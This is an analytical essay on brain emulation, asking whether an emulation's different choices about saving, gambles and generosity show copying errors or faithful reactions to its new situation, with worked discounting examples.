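# When a brain emulation chooses differently from the original person: legitimate preference change or copying error

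## Brain emulation and the comparison of choices before and after

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, not only its outward behaviour. In the usual account, a laboratory scans a person's brain in fine detail, turns the scan into a running program and gives the program a simulated or robotic body. If everything works, the program remembers what the person remembered and chooses as that person would. Many writers call this process "uploading". Nobody has done it to a human being or is close to doing so.

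One natural way to check a brain emulation is to test whether its values match those of the person who was scanned (the original). The original answers questions about saving for later, accepting gambles and sharing with strangers before the scan, and the emulation answers the same questions afterwards. Matching answers are some evidence of a good copy, but differing answers are harder to interpret. They may come from a copying error, or the copy may be accurate and have learned that backups of it exist, that its old body is gone, and that other copies of it may be running. A person who received such news might well start choosing differently, and an accurate copy of that person would do the same.

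### Emulation and imitation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes simulation from emulation in terms that later writers have kept. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of detail. More formally, suppose a system's state x changes by the rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I stands for the inputs. A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its own rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

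Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between emulation and imitation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the author's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. Similarly, a program trained on a record of someone's choices can repeat those choices but has little to go on in situations the record does not cover.

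In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) expect building an emulation to start with high-resolution microscopy of brain tissue. Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images and reconstructs the tissue in three dimensions, producing a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Before a computer can run the emulation, modellers have to add rules for how each cell responds to its inputs. They can base these rules on what is known about cells of that shape and type, or fit the model to recordings of brain activity. The emulation also needs a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations and carry out movements. With present methods, the recordings have to come from the living brain, while the slicing (into sections often just tens of nanometres thick) happens after death and destroys the tissue.

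### Where the field stands

Work on emulating human brains has barely begun. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Supercomputers have run networks about the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests that used simplified biology and did not copy any particular person.

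Emulation of small animals is much further along, but there is still little evidence that the models behave correctly. No laboratory has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The field also has no standard criteria for judging an emulation. The report's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), compares 12 landmark simulations and finds strong modelling of connections but "limited behavioral validation". It also suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation and to which Linssen and Koene both belong, reported in its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), that there were no validated working models, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

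Several attempts followed in 2026, nearly all with fruit flies. In March the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited result. A simplified model of about 140,000 brain neurons sends signals through a handful of output neurons to controllers in the body, which had already been trained to walk like a fly. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The missing internal states matter a good deal for studying values, because hunger and arousal are about the closest thing a fly has to changing preferences.

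The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body with so much skill built in can turn almost any signal into something that looks like behaviour, even the output of another animal's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked very much like a fly, but they call it biologically meaningless, and reviewers for *eLife* judged the evidence for that basic point solid. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a faithful brain model whenever a trained component stands between the brain and the behaviour.

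One way around this is to use a model without training it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a fly's wiring (172,433 neurons) using unchanged parameters from an earlier published model. They first tested 15 pathways whose role in the living animal biologists already know, and seven met criteria set in advance. When the model controlled a simulated body, it reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% for a control network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners.

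This result is weaker support for the wiring than it appears, because the network supplied only a single number for how attractive a smell was, and a hand-written rule used that number to compute the turn toward or away from the smell. When the researchers removed the fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, the fly reached no source in any of 20 runs. When they then set the attractiveness number by hand, it reached every source in all 20. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the loop and also traced the navigation to the hand-written rule. His own simulations used the two available maps of a fly's entire central nervous system, one female and one male. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis to sugar, and their legs resisted a push, but neither walked on six legs or flew stably until he added engineered controllers.

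A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out much of what a simulation needs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists the missing information, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. He regards simulating a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome as still a research problem. Nobody has come close to testing whether a model keeps an individual animal's preferences.

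### Measuring values before the scan

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and propose measuring it with a large battery of standard tests. The goal is to match the original's results rather than to score highly, so if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Most of the tests they describe cover memory, attention, reasoning, language and movement, and they mention social cognition and prosocial behaviour only briefly.

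An emulation could pass all such tests without preserving the original's values. It might remember the original's children perfectly but care about them less. Other people would rely on those values if the emulation managed the original's money or kept the original's promises. The original, too, presumably agreed to the scan hoping that someone with the same concerns would carry on.

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that any serious validation has to compare internal activity as well as behaviour, which seems right. But nobody can yet read the meaning of neural firing in general, as Linssen and Koene point out, let alone find a person's generosity in it. For now, choices are the most direct measure of values available. As with the worm and the fly, though, if engineers adjust the emulation until it reproduces the original's recorded answers, its agreement with those answers shows very little.

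The pre-scan baseline is the original's recorded choices and answers on a set of tests taken before the scan. For values, four kinds of question cover most of the ground:

- A discounting question offers 1,000 now or a larger sum in a year, and the tester varies the larger sum until the person has no preference. If that happens at 1,050, the person's discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight, is 5%.
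- A gamble offers a choice between a sure amount and a chance of more, such as 400 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth 500 on average, so someone who takes the 400 is paying for safety.
- In a dictator game the person receives 100 and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say in the matter.
- In a trust game the person may send part of a sum to a stranger. The experimenter triples whatever arrives, and the stranger then decides how much to send back, so that the amount sent reflects how far the person trusts others (and the amount returned, when the roles are swapped, how far others can trust the person).

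People do not answer such questions identically every time. Someone who gives away 30 in the dictator game this week may give 25 or 35 next month, even if nothing important happens in between. Any difference between the original's choices and the emulation's has to be judged against the size of this retest variation. If the original's gifts vary by 5 from one session to the next, a gift from the emulation that is 5 lower does not show that anything changed. Some of the variation comes from inattention and some from people trying to make a good impression, which is why Linssen and Koene want every test checked for consistency across occasions and examiners.

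Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation allows for this kind of difference. Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so two runs from almost the same starting state will drift apart. An emulation therefore only has to stay within the range expected of the original under the same noise. Retest variation is a practical estimate of part of that range. It has to be measured over repeated sessions before the scan, because a scan that destroys the brain leaves no original to retest.

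### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

A difference clearly larger than retest variation may come from fidelity loss, meaning an error or omission in copying or running the brain, or from the experience of becoming an upload. Linssen and Koene give many reasons to expect some fidelity loss, from missed synapses to coarse time steps. They also call becoming an upload a "radical existential change" and expect it to shift personality, needs, desires and goals. This shift, which better scanning would not prevent, "will confound the basis of comparison", most of all for tests of personality and spirituality. As a remedy, they suggest running the first test battery directly after the upload.

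"Confound" has its technical meaning here. The copying and the new situation occur together, so a before-and-after comparison measures only their combined effect. The passage offers no data and no estimate of the size or direction of the shift, which would be hard to provide with no uploads to study. But the argument requires only that the new situation could change the answers by more than retest variation. If it could, a mismatch alone cannot show a copying error.

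Matching choices before and after emulation do not prove that the copy is accurate either. Reproducing a brain's inner workings is meant to make the emulation respond to new situations as the person would, and waking up as software is a radically new situation. A program that had only learned the original's answers might keep giving them whatever new information it received. If the new situation should have changed the answers, an emulation that keeps them may be a worse copy than one that changes them. A copying error and a reasonable reaction could also cancel each other out, leaving the choice unchanged.

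Suppose Mara, a hypothetical 70-year-old, takes the tests before her scan and has a discount rate of 5% a year. Of that, 3 points are pure time preference, the part that would remain if she were certain to be alive to enjoy the later benefit and had no other practical reason to want it sooner. The other 2 points are hazard, her own estimate of her chance per year of ceasing to exist. To a close approximation the two parts add, so a benefit t years away gets the weight e^(−(0.03 + 0.02)t), and 1,000 in ten years is worth about 607 to her today. Testers can learn only the 5% total from questions about money. To split it, they must also ask her how likely she thinks she is to die in the coming year.

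Mara chooses 400 for certain over an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. In the dictator game, she gives a stranger 30 of her 100.

Mara's emulation might turn out to be more patient than she was. It may have concluded that it is no longer likely to die soon, which would lower the hazard without changing Mara's pure time preference. Or the copying may have damaged whatever in her brain made her impatient. Either would produce the same lower number on the discounting test.

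## What an emulation's choices should be compared with

Mara's emulation answers in a different situation than she did before the scan. Her pre-scan baseline is the obvious comparison, but we can't call the emulation's lower discount rate an error until we decide what the right rate would be in its situation.

### From noise to news

Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to differ from the original's recorded behaviour by as much as the original might have if it had been subject to the same noise. They thus compare the emulation with what the original would have done under noise it never experienced, rather than with what it did. This is reasonable because very small differences sometimes grow into different behaviour. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a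 "softer" form of emulation, in which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have behaved.

The same reasoning applies to news and circumstances. If we can excuse a difference caused by a random fluctuation that Mara never experienced, we can also excuse one caused by a fact she never learned, as long as she would have reacted to that fact in the same way. The case for excusing a difference caused by news is arguably stronger, because how she reacts to news is part of what the emulation should reproduce.

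Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria for brain emulation do not settle what an emulation's choices should be compared with. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database of the brain. The next are a model that produces basic brain activity such as sleep and waking, and one that produces the full range of human behaviour and learning. Level five, individual brain emulation, requires activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with "correct internal and behaviour responses" and most of the person's memories and skills. Three further levels concern filling the person's social role, having conscious experience and being the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom largely set these three aside because they consider them poorly understood and hard to turn into tests.

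Level five does not specify what makes a response correct in a new situation. Its comparison with other brains is also a weak test of whether values were preserved, because an emulation that had lost half of Mara's generosity could still resemble her far more than it resembled anyone else.

### A layered model of choice

A simple model helps to separate what a copy must share with the original from what may differ:

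choice now = f(values, beliefs, circumstances, noise)

values and beliefs next = U(values, beliefs, experience, noise)

Basic values are what the person cares about, such as her own later welfare, her safety or the welfare of strangers, and how much she cares about each. Beliefs include memories. Circumstances are the options open to her, along with her body, her money and the people around her. The function f is how she turns her values, beliefs and circumstances into a choice. U is the rule for how experience changes her, including how readily she believes what people tell her, how quickly her fear fades and whether a run of luck makes her bolder.

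*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) uses a similar pair of rules for AI personality clones, programs that imitate a person and need not model the brain. Brunet suspects that a person's state is fairly easy to clone, but that how the person changes is much harder to clone. Brain emulation may well have the same difficulty, because U depends on how synapses strengthen, weaken, grow and disappear, and a scan records the brain at a single moment.

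| Part of the model | In an accurate copy at start-up | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Basic values | Same as the original's at the scan | May change, but only as the original's would have after the same experience |
| Beliefs and memories | Same, including beliefs that have just become false | Should change as news arrives |
| Circumstances | May differ at once | May go on differing |
| Way of choosing (f) and of changing (U) | Same | Same, apart from changes that experience would also have made in the original |
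| Noise | Same size and pattern, different random values | Same size and pattern, different random values |

An accurate emulation of Mara would wake up believing that it had a 2% chance of dying in the coming year, because she believed this. When it learns that it is an emulation, that belief should change, and its choices may change too, while its basic values stay the same. Years of safety might later change those values. That would still be a faithful change if the same years would have changed Mara's values in the same way.

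The division between beliefs and values is a way to organize the analysis. Nobody knows of a separate store of values in the brain, and the same circuits may well carry both what a person believes and what she wants.

### The counterfactual standard

The model leads to the counterfactual standard: compare the emulation with what the original would have done in its situation, not with what the original did earlier. Let b be the original's baseline answer, e the emulation's answer, and x the answer the original would have given in the emulation's situation. Then

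e − b = (e − x) + (x − b)

The first bracket is the net effect of fidelity loss on this answer, and the second is faithful change. Retest variation blurs both.

Suppose Mara's baseline discount rate (b) is 5% and her emulation's (e) is 3.2%, a fall of 1.8 points. How much of that fall is faithful change depends on x, the rate Mara herself would have if she knew what the emulation knows. If x is 3.2%, the whole fall is faithful change. If x is 5%, the whole fall comes from copying errors. If x is 4%, one point is faithful and the other 0.8 is error. Testers can measure b and e, but not x. Linssen and Koene's comparison of test results amounts to measuring e − b, so the shift in outlook after an upload appears in their account as a confound.

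The meaning of x is unclear, since Mara cannot be a biological woman and an emulation at once. It could mean what the living Mara would do if she came to believe comparable facts, for instance that a new treatment had made her death very unlikely. People whose prospects or bodies have changed offer some evidence about that, though none of them has had a copy of themselves. Alternatively, x could mean what a flawless emulation of Mara would do in exactly the same situation. This second definition is better because it covers every case, but nobody has a flawless emulation to consult, so the first is a more practical way to estimate x.

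"Situation" must also exclude copying errors. If it included the missing synapses, every faulty emulation would pass, because Mara with the same damage would presumably have behaved the same way. The comparison therefore has to change what happens to her and what she learns while leaving the workings of her brain intact. Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, a simulated body that never releases a certain hormone could count as a new circumstance or as an omission in the copy.

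### Matching a distribution instead of a record

Because of noise, x is a range of likely answers. Brunet proposes that a clone should match that range, expressed as P(response | history, context), the probability of each response given the person's history and current situation. Brunet compares this to climate, which forecasters can predict much further ahead than the weather on a given day. A clone should still follow what the person actually does over short periods, but Brunet calls comparison with the original's later actions over long periods a "category error", since the original would not do the same thing twice either.

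The probabilities have to be conditional on the situation. Two people may both give away 30 on average, one by giving 30 to everybody and the other by giving 60 to those who seem poor and nothing to the rest. An emulation of the second person could match that average while giving 30 to everybody, as the first person does.

To apply the criterion, Brunet suggests repeated questions in comparable situations, scores that reward accurate probabilities, and a benchmark based on how much the person's own answers vary. An emulation would be easy to test this way, since an operator could restart it from the same saved state many times and record the spread of its answers. The original person's data are limited to the sessions she completed before the scan, all of them in her old life. Brunet accepts that no one can observe the full set of a person's possible histories. It has to be estimated from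 a few repetitions and a model, and any claim of fidelity should state that model's assumptions.

This weakness matters most in unfamiliar situations. Brunet recommends them because they best expose a person's underlying dispositions, but they are also the ones with the least data on the original. Waking up as software is an extreme example. The criterion is the right standard for comparison, but applying it requires data that is missing. It also tests only behaviour, so an imitation with the right probabilities would pass, even though an emulation's internal workings matter too.

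In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) asks whether a good copy of a slot machine should pay out on the same pulls as the original or be unpredictable in its own right. Brunet's criterion favours the second kind of copy, which has different outcomes but the same odds. But Shores argues that noise in the brain may be "wild", with rare, enormous jumps whose effects return at unpredictable intervals. A perfect copy might then drift far from the original, and the range of expected behaviour would become so wide that almost nothing fell outside it.

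Shores bases this on findings about the statistical pattern of neural noise and gives no evidence that people's values jump this way. If they did, the original's values would jump too. Steady answers from Mara over several years would count against frequent large jumps, though a few sessions could not rule out rare ones.

### Changed tastes or changed constraints

Economists have long argued over a similar problem, which is whether people who start to behave differently have new tastes or only new circumstances. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose treating tastes as stable and much the same in everyone, and explaining differences in behavior by prices and incomes. They define both very broadly, so that the "price" of something includes the time and skill it takes to enjoy it.

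Music is one of Stigler and Becker's main examples. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall described this as a taste growing stronger, but Stigler and Becker say that listening builds skill while the desire for appreciation stays the same. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of each hour, and people tend to consume more of something when it takes less time to get.

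On this approach, a lower hazard makes waiting less risky for Mara's emulation. Stigler and Becker would also question the 3 points of pure time preference in Mara's baseline. They say in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no time preference, and that they know of no important behaviour that assuming time preference has helped to explain. The layered model uses only their practice of looking for a changed constraint before concluding that values have changed. It does not require their stronger view about time preference, or that everyone have the same values.

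Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They object that explanations that appeal to changing tastes have "endless degrees of freedom". In *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (2016), a survey of the debate, Jacobs replies that explanations based on stable tastes have the same defect. With a complicated enough set of preferences, an economist can make any series of choices look consistent after the fact. If no changed circumstance is visible, the economist can assume a hidden one, and Jacobs gives the skills in Stigler and Becker's account as a prime example. Anyone defending a faulty emulation could likewise insist that it must have learned something.

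A result in consumer choice theory makes the objection more exact. Varian (1988), in *Revealed preference with a subset of goods*, found that if an observer records prices and purchases for all but one of the goods a person buys, essentially any record is compatible with the person choosing consistently. This holds even if the observer also knows the missing good's price or its quantity, but not both. van Bruggen, in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, later found a counterexample to the original proof for the case where only the quantity is missing, but gave a new proof, so the result still holds. The recorded purchases can test consistency to some extent if the observer can limit how much the person could have spent on the missing good. Similarly, an unmeasured motive can explain away almost any choice an emulation makes unless testers can limit how strong that motive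 could be.

The remedy is to measure the constraints separately. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus Preferences*, developed a method for finding the smallest change in tastes needed to make sense of a set of choices, and used it to ask how far prices and how far tastes had driven changes in tobacco consumption. Testers could treat Mara's emulation in the same spirit by asking how likely it thinks it is to cease to exist in the coming year:

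- If it answers 0.2%, adding her old 3 points of pure time preference gives 3.2%, exactly the observed rate, and no change in values is needed.
- If it answers 1%, the prediction is 4%, and 0.8 points remain unexplained.
- If it still answers 2%, the prediction is 5%, and the whole fall of 1.8 points remains.

Any unexplained difference is weak evidence of a copying error unless it is larger than retest variation. Even a perfect fit would not rule out an error, because damage may have produced the belief itself. For example, an emulation that felt safe whatever anyone told it would also answer 0.2%. Testers would have to check that the emulation's belief follows from the evidence it received, as Mara's beliefs followed from hers.

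Jacobs also notes that tests of stable preferences assume the person chooses rationally, while tests of rationality assume stable preferences, so inconsistent answers could mean either that the preferences changed or that the person chose irrationally. Jacobs adds that people who like to think of themselves as consistent may sincerely blame their circumstances when their preferences have changed. An emulation that explains its new patience by saying "I'm safer now" might therefore be wrong about why it became more patient.

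### Accurate copies and reasonable changes

Whether a copy is accurate and whether its change is reasonable are separate questions. In the table below, "reasonable" means only that the new choice makes sense given the true facts, leaving aside who should decide what makes sense.

| | Reasonable change | Unreasonable change |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate copy** | The emulation learns that it has reliable backups, lowers its hazard from 2% to 0.2%, and its discount rate falls to 3.2%. | Mara always panicked after upheavals. On learning what it is, the emulation panics too, and takes 10 for certain over an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. |
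| **Inaccurate copy** | The emulation fails to take in the news about backups and keeps its hazard at 2%. A second fault cuts its pure time preference from 3 points to 1.2, so its discount rate also falls to 3.2%. | A fault dulls its dislike of losing. It gives up 400 for certain to take an even chance of 700 or nothing, which is worth only 350 on average, and nothing it has learned explains the switch. |

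Only the top-left case is a legitimate change, meaning one that is both faithful and justified. The panic is faithful but not justified. Engineers who adjusted the emulation until it stayed calm might make it easier to live with, but they would also make it less like Mara. Time and reassurance would be a better response if they had helped her in the past. Other people might still have good reason not to act on decisions the emulation made while panicking.

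The faulty emulation that looks prudent is the hardest to catch. Its two faults cancel out, so its discount rate is exactly what a well-informed Mara's would have been, and e − x is zero on this question. The faults would show up only if the situation changed again. If the operator truthfully announced that every backup had been lost, the accurate copy's hazard would return to 2% and its discount rate to 5%, while the faulty copy's discount rate would stay at 3.2%. A match in one situation is therefore weak evidence that the copy is accurate, and the comparison has to cover responses across several situations, as Brunet's conditional probabilities do.

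A real emulation would fit partly into more than one cell. It could copy Mara's attitude to risk well but her generosity badly, or react sensibly to the news about backups but then panic that copies exist.

### When an unchanged emulation is the unfaithful one

A faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about survival by emulation may lose that enthusiasm once it finds out what the life is like. If the original person would have been disappointed by that life, the emulation should be too. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis (2025)*, a survey of people who work on preserving the dead or dying for possible revival, includes a respondent who reasoned that such an emulation would go on expressing enthusiasm "by definition". That holds at start-up, but not necessarily afterwards.

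If Mara would have moved from 5% to 3.2% but her emulation stays at 5%, then e − b is zero only because the emulation didn't make the change of −1.8 points that a faithful one would have made. It is 1.8 points above where she would have been.

One possible cause is a model that cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several scales. The plasticity scale runs from a completely static network, at the "pure simulation" end, to full growth and pruning of connections. The learning scale runs from none, through seconds and days, to years. A static emulation might reproduce Mara's baseline very well, since the baseline records how she was at about the moment of the scan, but it would lack most of U, the rule by which experience changes her.

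Sandberg and Bostrom's limiting case for the social-role level of success is a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original cannot tell whether replies come from the person or the emulation. Mara's friends and relatives know her as she was before the scan, so they might not notice that a copy was frozen. They could easily prefer it to an accurate one that had taken in the news and changed its mind.

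An unchanged answer, however, counts against the emulation only to the extent that there is independent reason to think Mara would have changed hers. She may have distrusted the company that runs the backups, in which case an accurate emulation would doubt its promises and keep its hazard near 2%. Or her habits with money may hardly have changed whatever happened to her.

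## Changed life expectancy, running speed and discounting

If the news would have changed Mara's answers at all, the change is easiest to calculate for her discount rate. People who expect to die soon have a practical reason to take benefits early, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect. The formula also puts an upper limit on how much of an emulation's extra patience could come from knowing that it is safer, although real people follow the formula only loosely.

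### Survival and the discount rate

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), the economist Menahem Yaari analysed how people should save and spend when they do not know how long they will live. Suppose someone promises Mara a benefit in t years, and it is worth something to her only if she is alive to enjoy it. Its value today is then the value it would have if she were sure to survive, multiplied by her chance of surviving that long. With pure time preference ρ, the first factor is e^(−ρt). With a constant hazard h, her chance of surviving t years is about e^(−ht). So

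weight of a benefit in t years = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(ρ + h)t)

and her discount rate is roughly ρ + h, pure time preference plus hazard. If the hazard varies over time, the rate at any moment is ρ plus the hazard at that moment.

Mara's pure time preference is 3%. The table shows how her discount rate depends on what she, or an accurate emulation of her, believes about the hazard.

| Believed situation | Hazard | Discount rate | Value today of 1,000 in one year | Value today of 1,000 in ten years |
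|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara before the scan | 2% | 5% | 951 | 607 |
| Emulation that trusts its backups | 0.1% | 3.1% | 969 | 733 |
| Emulation that fears its operator will switch it off | 20% | 23% | 795 | 100 |

Adding the two parts works well for small hazards but less well for large ones. If an emulation's true chance of being switched off within the year is 20%, the exact rate is about 25%.

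Greater safety can lower the discount rate by at most the 2 points that came from hazard, so if the emulation's rate fell to 1%, better survival prospects would leave 2 points of the 4-point drop unexplained. There is no such limit on how much fear can raise the rate. The limit on the effect of safety also depends on the person. The same news could lower the rate of a 90-year-old with a hazard of 15% by far more than it lowers Mara's.

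The example assumes for simplicity that Mara gets nothing from a benefit that arrives after her death, which could mislead a tester. Money would go to her children, and if she values their receiving it half as much as spending it herself, the hazard adds only about half as much to her discount rate. Her 5% would then consist of 1 percentage point from hazard and 4 from pure time preference. Her emulation, at a hazard of 0.1%, should discount at about 4.05%, and a tester who expected 3.1% would mistake the difference for a copying error.

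The other simplification is to assume a constant hazard. Adult death rates roughly double every eight years, so a 70-year-old whose hazard is 2% now faces an average of just over 3% a year over the next ten years and more than 5% over the next twenty. An emulation does not age in this way, so learning of its new life expectancy should change its answers about distant benefits more than its answers about next year.

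### When the hazard is unknown

A new emulation would have no life tables from which to estimate its survival. It might be safe for centuries, or its operator might go bankrupt within months. Peter Sozou's *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998) showed that this kind of uncertainty changes the shape of the discount curve as well as its height.

Suppose the emulation considers low hazards more likely than high ones, with probabilities that fall off exponentially and have a mean of k. A possible hazard λ then has the probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). If the hazard were λ, the chance of surviving t years would be e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible hazards, from zero to infinity, gives

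chance of surviving t years = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 20%, the emulation puts its chance of lasting ten years at one in three. If it knew the hazard was exactly 20%, its chance would be about 13.5%. The first figure is higher because the hazard may be low, and most of the chance of a long life comes from those cases.

With Mara's pure time preference of 3%, the uncertain emulation would discount a benefit one year away at about 21% a year and a benefit ten years away at about 14% a year. An emulation that was certain of its 20% hazard would discount both at 23%. Testers who asked only about one-year delays could hardly tell the two apart. If they also asked about ten-year delays, they might conclude that the first emulation had become inconsistent, since its rate depends on the delay.

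The emulation's plans are consistent. Each year it survives is evidence that the hazard is low, and after s years the expected hazard falls to k/(1 + ks). This is about 17% after one year and 10% after five, so its discount rate for near benefits falls from 23% to about 20% and then to 13%. An accurate copy that learns from experience should become more patient in this way, whereas a fault that only raised its pure time preference would not make the rate fall.

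Evolutionary biologists have applied similar reasoning to age. *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* (Chao, Szrek and colleagues, 2009) describes a later model by Sozou and Seymour in which young adults discount steeply because they do not know how dangerous their surroundings are. People discount less in middle age, because having survived suggests that their surroundings are fairly safe, and more again as they age. An emulation would resemble the young adult, whatever the age of the person scanned, because it would not know how dangerous its new surroundings were.

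The shape of the curve is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary people also discount less steeply over later periods. Bartels and Rips, in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, asked 53 students to compare sums of money across five successive seven-year periods. The students discounted by about 16% a year over the first period and by 7% to 9% a year over the later ones. A student's risk of death is far too small to explain this. Testers would have to compare the emulation's curve with the original person's, so they would need to ask the original person, before the scan, about several different delays.

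### Running speed

A computer could run an emulation faster or slower than a living brain. At ten times normal speed, the emulation would experience ten years of thought and waiting in each calendar year. If it gives less weight to later benefits by 3% for every year it experiences, the rate per calendar year is ten times as high:

e^(−0.03 × 10) = e^(−0.30) ≈ 0.74

A payment of 1,000 due next January would be worth about 740 to the emulation this January. Before the scan, the same payment was worth 951 to Mara, even though she thought she was twenty times more likely to die that year than the emulation thinks it is. A tester measuring in calendar time would find a discount rate of about 30% a year and might think that something had gone badly wrong with the copy.

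The hazard need not speed up along with the emulation. Fires, lawsuits and bankruptcies happen in calendar time, while some software faults may become more frequent the more computing the emulation does. If all the danger comes from the outside world, and s is the running speed relative to a living brain, then

rate per calendar year = sρ + h

If an emulation runs at ten times normal speed (s = 10), discounts by 3% per subjective year (ρ) and faces a hazard of 0.1% per calendar year (h), its discount rate per calendar year is sρ + h = 30.1%. At a tenth of normal speed, the rate is only 0.4%, and the emulation would seem very patient. If the operator paused the emulation until a delayed payment arrived, it would experience no wait, and only the hazard would contribute to its discount rate.

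All this assumes that pure time preference follows experienced time. This is plausible, since waiting is unpleasant because one experiences it, and people change through their experiences. But Mara may think in calendar years, as people who plan around birthdays and tax returns tend to do, and her emulation would then keep discounting by the calendar at any speed. Her baseline cannot show which kind of time she uses, because the two passed at the same rate throughout her life. General anaesthesia and long comas separate them a little, but these cases provide little evidence about discounting because few people make financial plans around them.

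The counterfactual standard is therefore hard to apply here. An emulation at ten times normal speed that discounts at 30% a year and one that still discounts at about 3% could each be an accurate copy, depending on a fact about Mara that nobody measured. The simplest remedy is to run the first tests at normal speed, where both assumptions imply the same discount rate. Testers could then change the speed and see which clock the emulation follows, but they could only infer that Mara would have done the same.

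### Interest rates and dated money

Choices about money may reflect the interest rate rather than patience, although the example has so far treated them as a direct measure of patience. Suppose Mara can both borrow and save at 5%, and a tester offers her 1,000 now or 1,060 in a year. Even if she badly wants the money now, she does better to choose the 1,060, borrow 1,000 today, repay 1,050 next year and keep 10. If the later sum is only 1,040, she should take the 1,000 and save it. She would therefore switch from the earlier sum to the later one at 1,050, however patient she was.

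Bartels and Rips trace this argument to the economist Irving Fisher, who held in 1930 that people should use the market interest rate to discount anything they can invest. Mara's baseline of 5% might therefore reflect the interest rate at her bank. A perfectly safe emulation with access to the same bank would still answer 5%, and a tester expecting 3.1% would wrongly conclude that it had failed to take in the news. If interest rates fell to 3.1% in the meantime, the emulation would appear to have reacted as the formula requires.

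Most people do not seem to reason like this. Bartels and Rips note that people often discount more steeply than interest rates can justify, and Chao and colleagues cite evidence that people often answer such questions as if they would spend the money on the day it arrived. The problem is greatest for someone like Mara, whose discount rate is close to what a bank might charge. Uploading could also cause it. An emulation might have no bank account or might owe its operator for computing time, and either would change its best choice between 1,000 now and 1,050 later.

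Experiences tied to a date avoid most of this difficulty. In one study, Bartels and Rips asked 28 students to imagine a lifelong job with as many days they loved as days they hated. The students then chose between extra good days in an earlier year and a larger number in a later one. Nobody can save a good day from 2010 to enjoy in 2012, so the interest rate does not matter. The students discounted good days less steeply than money, though they still discounted them over the nearer years. Some of the difference may arise because a year has room for only so many good days. For Mara, the equivalent might be extra afternoons with her grandchildren in a particular year. The comparison would work only if her emulation valued such afternoons about as much as she did.

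### Longer lives and greater patience

If people followed the survival formula, those with longer to live would be more patient. *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, by Sunde, Falk and Hermle, is the largest test of this and uses survey answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Each person chose five times between 100 euros (or the local equivalent) today and a larger sum in a year, and rated their willingness to give something up now for a later benefit. The researchers combined these answers into a patience score and used United Nations tables to estimate each person's remaining years of life from their age, sex and country.

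Sunde and colleagues compared differences between age groups across countries, because a simple comparison of countries would mix life expectancy with wealth, schooling and much else. For example, they tested whether the gap in patience between 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds differs between the United States and South Africa as expected from the life tables. Ten more years of life expectancy were associated with a patience score 16.3% of a standard deviation higher. The result hardly changed when they controlled for education, income, religion, language or how healthy people felt.

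The study is also relevant to Mara's age. Patience fell steadily with age when the researchers didn't account for life expectancy. When they compared people with the same number of years left, it rose until about age 60 and then levelled off or declined slightly. Much of older people's impatience may therefore come from having less time left, and an accurate emulation could lose that impatience on learning that it had more time.

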